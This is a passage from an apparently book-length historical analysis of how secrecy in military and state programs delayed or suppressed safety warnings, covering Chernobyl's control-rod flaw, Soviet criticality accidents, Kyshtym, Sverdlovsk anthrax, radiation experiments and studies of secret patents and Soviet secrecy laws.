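Nobody went to prison, but congressional investigators said that two of the people who raised the alarm, D'Angelo and Hafer, received lower performance ratings. She left the Defense Department, and he moved to missile programs. Christle, who had more senior protectors, later received a medal. Two admirals received reprimands, Elberfeld lost a promotion and Betti resigned.

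### Secrecy against embarrassment and lawsuits

In all these cases officials could at least say that they were protecting military secrets. That explanation was often weaker in the cases examined by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in 1994. The committee, chaired by the bioethicist Ruth Faden, collected records of nearly 4,000 experiments that the government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974.

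In the best-known experiment, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947, almost certainly without their informed consent. To protect workers, Manhattan Project doctors needed to know how fast the body excretes plutonium, so that they could estimate from a urine sample how much a worker had absorbed. The experiment involved a real wartime secret at first, since even the word "plutonium" was classified.

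By 1947 the war was over, and the motive for secrecy had changed. An Atomic Energy Commission official wrote that April that the agency should classify as secret, and not release, any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The committee found similar papers and concluded that officials had kept some information from the public to avoid embarrassment and legal liability, without a national security reason. This evidence is unusually strong because the officials recorded their motives at the time, in papers they didn't expect outsiders to read.

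The committee's records also include cases with a better military reason for secrecy. In December 1949, in what became known as the Green Run, the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine over the surrounding countryside so that the Air Force could practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. That purpose plausibly justified secrecy in 1949, but people living nearby did not learn of the release until 1986.

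Doctors in open hospitals also experimented on patients without telling them, so secrecy did not cause the plutonium doctors' failure to ask for consent. The Public Health Service watched Black men with syphilis go untreated in Tuskegee, Alabama, for forty years, and published results in medical journals during the study. Professional ambition and the low standing of the patients explain much of both cases. But people who don't know what happened to them can't complain, sue or ask for medical checks. The Tuskegee study ended within months of a newspaper story in 1972, whereas most of the plutonium patients' families learned the truth only after the reporter Eileen Welsome identified the patients in 1993. When government researchers wanted to exhume some of the bodies in the 1970s, they gave the relatives a misleading account of what the doctors had injected.

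Secrecy also hindered reform. In February 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson adopted strict rules for human experiments, based on the Nuremberg Code that American judges had set out after trying Nazi doctors. The rules required voluntary consent and were in some respects ahead of ordinary American medicine. But Wilson issued them in a top secret memorandum that stayed classified until 1975. Although the Army circulated its own version, the committee found that the rules reached researchers unevenly, and many of the people bound by them may never have seen them.

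## Accident investigations in secret programs

Accident investigators start with a wrecked reactor or an injured worker and trace the causes backward, often using logs and letters that staff wrote before the accident. This helps them find out who knew of a hazard, whom they told and where the report stopped. A written warning reached the Chernobyl plant more than two years before the explosion, but two men who saw a nuclear accident at a Soviet plutonium plant in 1953 told nobody.

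Chernobyl was a civilian power station, but its reactors came from the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the closed ministry that also ran the Soviet nuclear weapons program. The fullest account of the accident is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7 after the group of safety advisers who wrote it for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It corrects the group's first report, from 1986, and reprints the findings of a Soviet commission that had reviewed the design documents.

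### How an emergency stop could raise the power

A reactor keeps running because each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split more atoms. Operators slow the reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core. The Chernobyl reactors, a Soviet type called the RBMK, were cooled with water, which also absorbs some neutrons. Graphite absorbs far fewer. The designers attached a length of graphite below the absorbing section of each rod, so that when an operator raised the rod, graphite filled the space and kept the water out. This gave each rod a stronger effect on the reaction.

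The graphite was shorter than the core. With a rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle, with 1.25 meters of water at each end. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom before the absorber got there, so the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up for a few seconds. If enough other rods were already partway in, they outweighed this effect. If nearly all the rods were fully raised, pressing the emergency stop could increase the power. The added power then boiled more water, and because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, the power rose again.

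On the night of April 25–26, 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's reactor 4 was testing whether a turbine could run the cooling pumps while it slowed to a stop. The reactor's power unexpectedly fell almost to zero, and the crew raised more control rods to bring it partway back. At 1:23:40 a.m. an operator pressed the emergency stop, which began lowering the rods into the core. Within seconds the power surged and the reactor burst. Nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but the IAEA's advisers think the descending rods were probably decisive.

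### A warning that reached the plants

Many accounts say that the designers knew about the rods and told nobody. In fact they told every plant that had an RBMK.

Engineers measured the effect in late 1983 while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, and again while starting up Chernobyl's reactor 4. On December 23 the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the scientific supervisor of the design, warned that the effect was dangerous and predicted that closer analysis would find other dangerous situations. In February 1984 the chief designer's institute wrote to other organizations and all the plants that it intended to let operators fully raise no more than 150 of the reactor's 211 rods, and to keep the rest at least half a meter inside the core.

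The limit never came into force, the designers did not change the rods, and the matter was apparently forgotten. According to the IAEA's advisers, there seems to have been a widespread belief that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur. Those conditions occurred in almost every detail in April 1986.

The notice also did little to help the operators. Their procedures already required them to shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 rods remained in the core, but they thought this limit was meant to keep the power even across a very large core. Nobody had explained that the emergency stop might not work with too few rods. They also had no gauge for the number of rods. A computer about 50 meters from the control desk calculated it, and each calculation took 10 to 15 minutes. After the accident, technicians at another plant used the recorded data to calculate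 a value of eight.

The first three steps of reporting worked quite well. Engineers noticed the flaw, described it in writing and told the organizations that could fix it. The failure came at the fourth step, acting on the report. Even the proposed action was weak, since the half-meter rule would still have let operators run the reactor with the equivalent of only three to five rods, according to the Soviet commission.

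Secrecy probably contributed to the delay by shielding the designers from anyone who could have forced them to act. Until shortly before the accident, the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the designers' own ministry. The IAEA's advisers think an independent review would surely have found the design's faults. Fear explains little of the delay, since nobody seems to have suffered for writing the letters. Similar delays can happen without a police state. Sandia's engineers, for example, waited more than fifteen years for the American government to deal with their warning about older bombs.

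### The Leningrad accident of 1975

The Soviet authorities handled an earlier warning with much more secrecy. On November 30, 1975, a fuel channel broke in the first RBMK, at the Leningrad plant, and radioactive material escaped. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. The ministry set up a commission, whose papers from May 1976 show that its members understood the design was at fault. The same papers record the Kurchatov Institute's view that the reactor needed a faster emergency shutdown system. The designers installed one after Chernobyl. Its rods enter the core in 2.5 seconds, compared with 18 for the old ones.

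The people who ran the other plants did not learn the real cause. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the Chernobyl test, testified that he had not known of earlier accidents at reactors of the same type. Shlyakhter and Wilson write in *Chernobyl* that this would horrify a Westerner but surprise nobody from the Soviet Union, and they call the disaster an inevitable result of secrecy.

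That goes too far, because the designers knew all the secrets and still did not fix the reactor. But the Leningrad case is good evidence for a narrower claim about the fifth step, sharing the lesson. The Leningrad crew had also been running with far fewer than 15 rods in the core, so Chernobyl's operators would have learned from an honest account that this was dangerous. They would not have learned about the effect of the emergency stop, because nobody measured it until 1983. Still, they might have been less willing to carry on with eight rods.

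### What the Soviet delegation said in Vienna

In August 1986 a Soviet delegation told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the Chernobyl accident came from an extremely improbable combination of rule-breaking by the staff. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible and did not try to develop other explanations. Their first report therefore put most of the blame on the operators, and several of its charges turned out to be wrong.

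| Charge in 1986 | Later finding |
|---|---|
| The crew broke a rule against running the reactor below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed before the accident |
| The crew switched off a protection system that would have saved the reactor | The procedures required them to switch it off at low power, and if left on it might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
| The crew broke the rules by disabling the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had approved this, though the Soviet commission still counted it as a violation. It did not affect the accident |
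| The crew kept too few rods in the core | True, but it mattered for a reason nobody had told them |

Some Soviet scientists had reached a better explanation within days. On May 1, V.P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's research group on RBMK safety, told the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the core's design had caused the accident, not the operators. On May 9 he wrote to the country's leaders. The institute later compared 13 possible explanations with the recorded data, and only the one about the rods fit. But in June, Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of a government science council that paid little attention to similar calculations and blamed the staff. He had a conflict of interest because his own institute had supervised the design.

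Nikolai Steinberg, who chaired the Soviet commission, told Nuclear Engineering International that the Politburo had privately reached a fairly objective view in the summer of 1986 and stressed the designers' errors. He does not know why the delegation gave foreigners a different account, but he guesses that the ministry persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation. The design institutes also refused to give his commission the data recorded during the accident. He got the data from the evidence for the criminal trial, a collection of radioactive papers in a room at the Supreme Court.

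Steinberg had been chief engineer at Chernobyl, which may have made him sympathetic to the operators. But he says that much of the critical research came from specialists inside the ministry, and that the design institutes' own 1991 report reached the same main conclusions as his.

The delegation in Vienna had strict orders not to meet foreigners or answer their questions. Its leader, Valery Legasov, got the policy relaxed, according to a colleague quoted by Shlyakhter and Wilson. That October, Legasov reportedly told the Soviet Academy of Sciences that he had not lied in Vienna but had not told "the whole truth".

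The correction began when some foreign physicists could not reproduce the power surge using the data from Vienna, so they looked for a missing cause and suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. The delegation had withheld the most important fact, but it had released enough data for outsiders to notice the gap.

The Soviet government gave everyone outside the program a false account of the accident, but it still learned from the accident and repaired the other reactors. Less than six weeks after the explosion, the designers announced that operators would have to keep nearly all the control rods at least 1.2 meters inside the core.

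People living under the fallout had much less protection. Shlyakhter and Wilson report that officials removed about six pages on contamination in Belorussia and Russia from the Vienna report and then classified the rest at home, so American experts knew more than Soviet citizens did. In early May 1986, officials in Belorussia stopped private appeals for children not to drink milk, saying the appeals might cause panic. Milk was the main source of radioactive iodine for many children. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident, and the iodine probably caused a large share of them.

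### Dyatlov's objections

In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced Dyatlov to ten years in prison, though the authorities released him early. He told the IAEA's advisers that a faulty control system had caused the loss of power before the test, and they dropped their earlier claim that an operator had caused it. He still thought they had treated his staff unfairly. In a 1995 article he argued that the reactor violated Soviet design rules, and that operators could not be expected to guard against a danger they had never heard of.

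The advisers accept the first point but not all of his conclusions from it. The plan called for a test at 700 megawatts. When the crew could reach only 200, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping to think, and they were already running with too few rods. The advisers think running the test at 200 megawatts was not sensible, even though no rule forbade it.

Dyatlov had an obvious interest in blaming the designers, and the advisers are probably right that he should have stopped the test. But his main complaint agrees with the Soviet commission's finding that RBMK operators did not know the emergency stop depended on the number of rods in the core. The commission also described bonuses and penalties that encouraged operators to choose production over safety.

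The commission contrasted this with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Edward Frederick, an operator who made wrong decisions there, was never a defendant in court, and he later described his mistakes at an international conference so that engineers could learn from them. A Soviet operator who had followed Dyatlov's trial would have had little reason to do the same.

### Twenty-two accidents in processing plants

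A criticality accident is an unplanned chain reaction in uranium or plutonium, the danger Feynman went to Oak Ridge to address. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 22 such accidents in plants processing these materials. The American and Russian specialists who wrote it used original Soviet notes and talked to people with personal knowledge of the accidents.

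| Period | Soviet Union or Russia | United States | Britain | Japan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1959 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1960–1968 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 1969–1999 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 22 |

Seven of the 13 Soviet and Russian accidents happened at Mayak, the plutonium plant in the Urals. The totals don't account for how much material each country handled, so they can't show which was more careful.

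In both the Soviet Union and the United States, the rate of criticality accidents peaked at about one a year around 1960 and then fell to about one a decade. American specialists published a review of such accidents in 1967 so that others could avoid repeating them, but almost nothing about the Soviet accidents was generally available until the review's 2000 edition. Yet Soviet plants improved at about the same time as American plants. By 1968, the Soviet plants had replaced more than 95% of their vessels with narrower or otherwise safer ones. This is fairly strong evidence that a secret program can learn from its own accidents, although foreign plants could not learn from the Soviet accidents.

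The first accident on the list happened at Mayak on March 15, 1953, while Beria was still running the bomb project. Two operators were moving plutonium solution between vessels when it foamed and became hot. The building had no radiation alarm, and neither man was trained for this kind of accident. They diluted the solution, divided it between other vessels and went on with their shift. They chose not to report it. Their managers found out two days later, when one of the men became seriously ill. He eventually lost both legs.

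Investigators found that someone had earlier moved five liters of solution without recording it, so the vessel held more plutonium than the operators expected. They never learned who did it. That person may have been afraid to admit it, or may have forgotten a routine transfer. The two operators' silence is easier to explain, because they did not expect any harm to their health. Fear could have contributed, but McLaughlin and colleagues give no evidence of it.

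### A wrong number over the telephone

On December 15, 1965, a shift supervisor at Mayak told an operator to heat a batch of uranium residue in a furnace meant only for material containing less than 1% uranium. This broke the safety rules, because the batch had not come from the low-uranium waste. The laboratory tested a sample and found that it contained 44% uranium. It recorded the result in its own sample book but did not send it to the recovery section.

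An operator there noticed that the result was missing and rightly telephoned to ask for it. The laboratory gave the figure for batch 1826 instead of batch 1726. The wrong figure was 0.32%, too low by a factor of about 138. The next day an operator put five kilograms of the residue into a dissolving vessel. According to the label, the residue contained about 16 grams of uranium. It actually contained about 2.2 kilograms, and the vessel's limit was 0.3 kilograms.

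The chain reaction started and stopped 11 times. By then the plant had radiation alarms, which worked, and everyone evacuated. Nobody received a dose large enough to cause illness. An engineer ended the accident by going in for about 20 seconds and dropping a ball of neutron-absorbing cadmium foil into the vessel.

The laboratory knew about the danger, but the report in its sample book did not reach the people handling the batch. Neither threats nor secrecy rules are needed to explain that, since a busy hospital laboratory could make the same mistake. Secrecy may have mattered at the fifth step. In January 1963 the Siberian Chemical Combine, another closed Soviet plant, had an accident after someone wrote down a uranium content ten times too low and the laboratory then telephoned the result for the wrong vessel. It is not known whether anyone at Mayak had heard about this accident.

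### The supervisor who went back

On the evening of December 10, 1968, staff at Mayak found that a tank held about 480 grams of plutonium, 80 grams over its limit. A layer of plutonium-rich organic solvent had collected on top of the liquid. The shift supervisor decided to remove the solvent with rubber hoses and a glass bottle and pour it into a 60-liter vessel. The regulations prohibited both the improvised equipment and a vessel of that shape. As an operator emptied the bottle for the second time, he saw a flash, felt heat, dropped the bottle and ran.

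When the alarms sounded, everybody evacuated to a tunnel. The radiation control supervisor, who was responsible for keeping people out, told them not to go back. The shift supervisor insisted on returning, and the radiation control supervisor resisted but eventually went with him. The radiation rose as they approached the room, and the radiation control supervisor forbade him to go any farther. The shift supervisor then deceived the radiation control supervisor into leaving and went in alone.

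Nobody saw what he did next, but investigators concluded from the solution on the floor that he had tried either to move the vessel or to pour its contents down a drain. This set off another chain reaction, larger than the first. He received a dose of about 2,450 rem, several times the usual lethal dose, and died about a month later. The operator lost both legs and a hand but was still alive 31 years later.

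McLaughlin and colleagues do not explain why the supervisor went back. They write that one fatal accident, which they leave unnamed, came from a supervisor's "excessive concern" to bring a process within its limits before management found out. That description fits this case, but it accounts only for the forbidden transfer. By the time he deceived the officer, everyone knew from the alarms that something had gone badly wrong, so fear of his bosses finding out does not readily explain his return. They conclude that managers should encourage staff to report their own mistakes, and should care more about learning than about punishing.

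People outside the Soviet Union also made the mistake of going back too early. In 1964, an operator at a private uranium plant in Rhode Island received a fatal dose of radiation after mistaking a bottle of concentrated solution for a weak one. About 90 minutes later, the superintendent and a supervisor went in to drain the tank. The superintendent unknowingly started a second chain reaction when he switched off the stirrer, and both men received significant doses. They were trying to make the plant safe, as the Mayak supervisor may have been.

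### Two accidents in the autumn of 1957

Two plants that made plutonium for bombs had serious accidents within two weeks of each other in 1957. On September 29, a tank of liquid waste exploded at Mayak. Its cooling had failed, so the waste dried out and grew hotter until the salts in it blew up. Radioactive dust settled over a strip about 300 kilometers long. The accident is named after the town of Kyshtym because Mayak's own city was secret.

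On October 10, workers at Windscale, in northwest England, discovered that fuel was burning inside one of their two reactors. They had been heating the reactor to release energy that builds up in graphite under radiation, and their instruments were not in its hottest parts. So at both sites the danger grew before anyone noticed. The two governments then responded very differently.

| | Kyshtym | Windscale |
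|---|---|---|
| First public notice | None. A regional newspaper described the strange glow in the sky as northern lights | Within days |
| Protection of residents | Officials moved about 10,000 people over roughly two years, mostly without telling them why | A public ban on milk from about 200 square miles |
| First official account | 1989 | November 1957 |
| What the government withheld | The accident itself | The full inquiry report until 1988, and the release of radioactive polonium until the 1980s |

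Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the full report on the Windscale accident secret because he feared it would spoil his plans for nuclear cooperation with the United States. The version he published blamed poor instruments and faulty judgment by the staff. But the government could not have collected milk from hundreds of farms without explaining why. It told families what they needed to know while keeping the embarrassing details secret. Windscale is therefore useful evidence that a military program can keep its technology secret and still tell its neighbors about the danger.

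Western governments helped keep the Soviet secret. The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned the Kyshtym explosion in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Files the CIA released the next year showed it had received reports of the accident long before. It may have wanted to protect its sources, or to avoid frightening Americans about their own plants. Either way, engineers at Hanford, which also stored liquid nuclear waste in tanks, could read nothing reliable about the explosion for about thirty years. In 1992 Shlyakhter and Wilson wrote that data on it had only recently come out.

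### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in southern Sverdlovsk, a large city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military biology base in the city, which would have meant the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 treaty against biological weapons.

The official story was believable because anthrax did occur in the region's livestock. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, thought it plausible after Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988. Like the IAEA's advisers two years earlier, he relied on evidence that the Soviet government had selected.

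Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had better evidence. They had examined dozens of the dead and found the worst damage in the chest, a sign that the victims had breathed in the spores. When the KGB confiscated the hospital's records, the doctors kept their notes and tissue samples. They published their findings in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Meselson's team visited the city in 1992 and 1993. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, used a list of the dead to find their families and asked where each person had lived and worked in early April 1979. The team mapped these places and found that most lay in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometers from the military base to the southern edge of the city. Animals had also died in villages along the same line, up to about 50 kilometers away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown steadily in that direction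 on Monday, April 2.

Contaminated meat would have caused cases wherever people bought it, regardless of the wind. In 1994 Meselson and his colleagues concluded in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that spores had escaped from the base. At least 66 people had died. President Boris Yeltsin had already said in 1992 that the military was responsible, but the map let other scientists check the claim without having to trust him.

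The map could not show what went wrong inside the base. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir that workers had removed a clogged filter from a drying machine. By his account, their supervisor left a note but did not record the removal in the logbook, and the next shift checked the logbook and started the machine. Alibek was not there, so this is hearsay.

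At the Oak Ridge uranium plant in June 1958, a night supervisor discovered uranium solution leaking through a valve. He did not record the leak in the log, and accounts conflict about whether he told his replacement. Later that day, uranium solution collected in a drum and started a chain reaction, which gave seven workers significant doses of radiation.

At Sverdlovsk, secrecy did the clearest damage after the release. Inhaled spores can remain in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease, and antibiotics can prevent it if people take them early enough. Some of the victims fell ill more than a month after April 2. If the base had immediately told the city's doctors what had escaped and which way the wind was blowing, the doctors could very probably have saved some of these people. They had to identify the disease from the bodies of the first victims, while officials warned the public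 about contaminated meat.

### Accidents that did not happen

An investigator who studies only accidents will nearly always find a warning that somebody ignored. Suppose a secret plant receives 200 warnings, acts on 190 and ignores 10, three of which lead to accidents. Investigators who look into those three accidents will find an ignored warning behind each one, and might conclude that the plant never listens to its staff, even though it acted on 95% of the warnings.

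Investigators could also miss a real difference between two plants. If a second plant ignored 100 of its 200 warnings but was lucky and also had only three accidents, the investigators' reports on the two would look much the same. The losses calculated earlier for the reporting chain would be hard to measure in practice for the same reason, because nobody can estimate how often a step fails without knowing how often it succeeds.

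Hindsight adds to the difficulty because it makes the Kurchatov Institute's letter of December 1983 look like the most important paper in the file. At the time, the letter was one of many proposals for improving the RBMK, and readers could not know which would matter.

Accidents in open industries offer a limited comparison, because they show which failures happen without secrecy. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's designer wrote a memo urging the company to warn its other customers. The memo was still going around the company in March 1979, when the same mistake caused the accident at Three Mile Island. The company was private and its engineers could resign, yet the warning stalled in much the same way as the one about the RBMK's rods. But the Americans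 held a public inquiry and published the memo within a year, while the IAEA's correction on Chernobyl took six years.

These cases are therefore better evidence of what secrecy does after an accident than of how often it causes one. To measure that frequency, researchers would need a program's complete file of warnings, including the ones it handled properly. No such file is public for any of the plants described here.

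## Comparisons across programs in numbers

Histories and accident reports cover the programs that somebody thought worth writing about. Researchers can reduce this selection bias by counting every program of one kind, or every firm or university department that a policy affected. A few political scientists and economists have done this for coercion or secrecy, although they could count only what left a record, such as test dates, files, patents and journal articles.

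### Seventeen nuclear weapons projects

Hymans, the political scientist who studied Iraq's centrifuge program, counted every country that had started a dedicated nuclear weapons project by 2012.

| Project began | Projects | Succeeded | Failed | Undecided | Average time to a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | About 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 (Iran) | About 17 years |

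One would expect later projects to do better, since nuclear knowledge and equipment became much easier to get. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the 17 projects, all seven early projects would have succeeded only about once in 160 tries. The true odds are less extreme, because Hymans could see the results when he chose 1970 as the dividing line. The 17-year average is also based on only three projects.

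Hymans blames management. A nuclear weapons project needs many highly educated people to think creatively and cooperate, and he argues that managers get this by respecting their professional judgment. Most rulers of the later projects relied on greed and fear instead. Their scientists stopped feeling like professionals, officials learned to avoid attention, and people put their effort into shifting blame. He traces this to states with weak protection for civil servants, where any technical decision can become political.

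One of his examples shows what can happen when a ruler has no trusted expert to correct him. After the Second World War, Argentina's president, Juan Perón, put the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter in charge of the country's nuclear program. Hymans calls Richter "part con man and part madman". In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion, and he realized his mistake only when the rest of the world laughed. According to *You Can’t Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), a review of Hymans's book, Perón had alienated Argentina's own scientists. Foreigners could correct him only because he made the claim in public.

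The Soviet Union fits the theory poorly, because it was highly coercive and built a bomb quickly. Hymans replies that its bureaucracy was a variation on the western European kind and was good at "big science". He may be right, given how much freedom the leading Soviet physicists seem to have kept. But he admits that the quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure. Anyone who rates a country's management after learning whether it got the bomb may also rate the countries that failed too harshly.

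North Korea is a harder case for Hymans's argument. He pointed to its first nuclear test, in 2006, which essentially fizzled, and to a second in 2009 that also went wrong. The country has held four more tests since he wrote, and the last, in 2017, was far more powerful. One of the most coercive states in the world has therefore built working weapons, though it took decades. That fits his claim that coercion slows a project, but it also shows that coercion does not always stop one.

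### Other explanations for the slowdown

Export controls are another possible explanation for the slowdown. Hymans accepts that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty closed off the easiest routes to a bomb, but he says its controls became formidable only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. This timing is good evidence that the treaty doesn't explain the whole slowdown, but it could still have had a smaller effect. The treaty came into force in 1970, the year at which he divides his data, and from then on a member state that wanted a bomb had to hide the work from inspectors and foreign suppliers. Some of the delay that Hymans attributes to coercion may therefore have come from secrecy.

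Poverty explains less about which programs succeeded. China built its bomb during and after a famine, while Iraq and Libya had oil money and failed. Libya bought everything on offer from A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology, and in 2003 inspectors found much of it still in its packing crates. Hymans also doesn't think the later leaders simply cared less. In his view, leaders lose interest because a project is going badly, and France's project did well with very tepid political support.

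The unopened crates also fit a different theory. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer compared Iraq and Libya and put more weight on weak state institutions, which left their leaders poorly equipped to plan and supervise such complicated work. Hymans's typical ruler, by contrast, interferes too much. The difference matters for a rich country with a competent civil service. Its leaders could still ruin a project by bullying the staff if Hymans is right, but if Braut-Hegghammer is right, the failures in Iraq and Libya are a poor guide to what would happen in such a country.

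Seventeen projects are too few to settle this, especially because rulers who terrorize officials also weaken the institutions those officials run. Comparisons within one country are more useful, because its wealth and institutions change less. Hymans says the Chinese project did badly when Mao was "manhandling" the Communist Party and well when the party kept him at bay. Hibbs credits Nie Rongzhen for its success, describing him as a gifted manager who was free to run it. Iraq's program likewise slowed after Saddam's son-in-law took over. Hibbs agrees that the book's case studies show that good management matters, but notes that Hymans aims for a far more ambitious general theory.

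### The paperwork of secrecy

In *Costing secrecy*, the economic historian Harrison (2015) tried to measure how much work secrecy creates, using the digitally cataloged files of the KGB, the Soviet security police, in Lithuania. Soviet offices tracked every secret document from its creation until they burned or archived it. The tracking records were also secret, so officials had to track those too. When one KGB department changed hands in 1965, the officers signed over about 2,600 pages of ledgers and only 1,400 pages of documents in files.

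Between 1954 and 1982, a fairly calm period, this kind of record-keeping produced 34% of the KGB management files that survive in the collection, more than any other activity Harrison could identify. He compared this with the US Departments of Defense, State and Justice in 2010, where protecting secrets cost 3.1% of the direct costs of the activities concerned.

The Soviet figure is 11 times the American one, but it is a share of files, while the American figure is a share of spending. A ledger can fill many pages while taking little staff time. The KGB in Lithuania was also a small secret police force, whereas the American total includes the pay of the armed forces, and American officials had computers by 2010. A comparison with an American security agency in the 1970s would be fairer, but no public records allow one.

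The Soviet figure also depends on which files survived. For 1983 to 1991 the share is 71%, largely because the KGB shredded most of its open files as it left Lithuania and kept others that it would normally have thrown away. Harrison calls the comparison with the United States "highly preliminary". The gap is wide enough that the KGB's burden was probably heavier, but the ratio is unreliable.

This burden gives staff a small reason not to report errors in writing. A written warning in a secret program is itself a secret document, so someone has to log it, store it and account for it each time it changes hands.

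Harrison thinks a little secrecy makes a state more capable and a lot makes it less so. In a review of Harrison's later book, *Secret Leviathan*, the economist Åslund (2023) admires the work but doubts that a little secrecy helps. He points out that the four Nordic countries have been extremely open since the 18th century and have the least corruption and the most capable governments in the world. But they keep military secrets, so their record is a better argument against secrecy in ordinary government than against classifying weapons research.

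### Officials after the 1947 secrecy law

In June 1947 a new Soviet law threatened officials with long prison terms if they disclosed a state secret by accident or through carelessness. In *Secrecy and State Capacity*, Harrison (2017) treats the law as a natural experiment, an event that changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to what the researcher is studying. Stalin wanted to stop officials and scientists from sharing information with the country's wartime allies, but it also caused trouble in the labor camps.

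The location of each camp was a state secret. A commandant ordering food had to tell the railway where to deliver it and identify his camp to the State Bank before he could pay, but both were now crimes. The new rules for handling documents were top secret, so officials cleared only for "secret" papers could not read the rules they might go to prison for breaking.

Commandants complained to their superiors in writing, which made the superiors share the responsibility. The superiors set up consultations and working groups with other agencies. These groups came up with several solutions, but even after years of discussion nobody would take responsibility for approving one. Officials at every level found workarounds and gradually became less afraid, so business slowed but did not stop.

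Despite their fear, the commandants told their superiors about the problem, and the news was passed up the hierarchy. The failure came at the fourth step of the reporting chain, acting on the report. The commandants had good reason to speak up, because the problem was not their fault, they could not hide it, and reporting it spread the blame. An engineer who has made a mistake that nobody else has noticed is in the opposite position. The case is therefore better evidence that fear delays decisions than that it suppresses reports.

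It is a weak natural experiment in one respect, because the law applied to everyone and left no unaffected camps for comparison. Harrison concludes from a thick file of letters that officials lost many thousands of working hours, but he cannot count them.

In his wider account, Harrison traces Soviet secrecy to the Bolsheviks' habits as an underground party and their wish to stay in power. The Russian economist Fomin (2024), in *Миф о Левиафане* ("The Myth of Leviathan"), disagrees and thinks the main cause was the threat of war. If underground habits were responsible, he argues, secrecy should have been tightest in the early years, when the old conspirators were in charge. But the government published plenty of statistics in the 1920s, became more secretive from about 1932 as it prepared for war, and relaxed somewhat after 1956. He adds that wartime Britain also stopped publishing economic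 statistics and secretly monitored public opinion.

Fomin also notes that losing secret papers had been a crime since November 1943, punishable by up to ten years in prison. If so, the 1947 law was less of a break with the past than Harrison suggests, although the letters show that officials reacted to something. The law came with a publicity campaign and a longer list of secrets, which may have frightened people as much as the penalties did.

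Some of Fomin's article is polemical. He says there was nothing secret about the political trials of the late 1930s, which is true of the show trials but ignores the hundreds of thousands of people the police executed in secret. He does not dispute the 34% figure or the story of the camps. His point about war is more persuasive, and if he is right about the cause, Harrison's findings may apply more widely, because democracies also face military threats.

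### Secret patents in wartime America

American patent records provide better evidence on secrecy alone. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret and put the application on hold. Inventors who disobeyed risked losing their patent rights and, from 1941, up to two years in prison. They could not appeal. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber, and on November 30, 1945, it canceled nearly all that were still in force.

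Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied what happened to these inventions and the firms behind them. He measured each invention's later influence by counting citations to it in later patents. Secret patents received over one and a half times as many citations as others of the same type and year, but this doesn't show that secrecy made them influential, because officials chose the more important inventions to keep secret.

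Gross instead compared long secrecy with short secrecy. An invention filed in 1940 might stay secret for five years, and one filed in early 1945 for only a few months. He compared each secret patent with others from the same year and field. Among firms without government research contracts, the secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The difference appears mainly in citations from inventions three or four years later and then fades. Long secrecy seems to have delayed further work without causing people to forget the original idea.

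He found no such effect for firms with government research contracts. These firms could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, which may be why they lost less. If so, a secret program can avoid some of the damage by telling the people who need to know. But the contractors also had a government customer that wanted their work, which could explain the result just as well.

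Secrecy orders also seem to have changed what some firms worked on. Firms that received them at the highest rates were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, at least until 1960. Most of this effect came from small firms and firms without government contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, but Gross doubts it because he would then expect large firms to have reacted more strongly.

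The policy did keep secrets. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents did not become noticeably more common in books until 1945, when the orders were ending. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret much longer, so his results do not cover the most secretive program of the war.

Lessons from faults, like inventions, have to reach people who can use them. A delay of three or four years may be tolerable for a new kind of plastic, but it would be much worse for a warning about a safety test that other laboratories are already using.

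### Dismissed scientists

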